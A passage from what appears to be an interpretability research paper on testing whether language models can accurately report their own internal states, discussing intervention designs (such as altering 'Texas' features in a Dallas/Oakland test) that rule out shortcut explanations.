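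| Reporting preferences (Plunkett and colleagues) | Nothing within a trained model | To recall a description of the agent |
| Explaining the effect of a cue (Guo and colleagues) | The model's behaviour, through unplanned drift | To simulate its answers |
| Predicting accuracy (Yax and colleagues) | Nothing | To report consistency |

As the first two rows show, interventions don't remove every shortcut. Lowering agreement in the middle layers may also make the final answer less certain, and a model could learn to report that uncertainty instead. The coin toss guarantees that the cue is an effect of the intervention, but that effect may not be the intended state. The experimenter therefore needs several interventions that change agreement in different ways, and others that keep agreement the same but change certainty or cause an equal disturbance. A model that relied on a side effect would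 then be wrong on some of the training examples.

The test about Dallas and Oakland could supply training examples of this kind for circuit engagement. The experimenter could train a model on answers with a stronger or weaker route through the state, and on answers with an unrelated disturbance, but leave out the alteration that makes the "Texas" features more active while cutting them off from "Austin". If the trained model handled that case correctly, it would have learned more than to report how active the features are. It would also have to report correctly on a circuit absent from training, such as the two paths for addition, before anyone could conclude that it had learned more than a probe for one kind of question.
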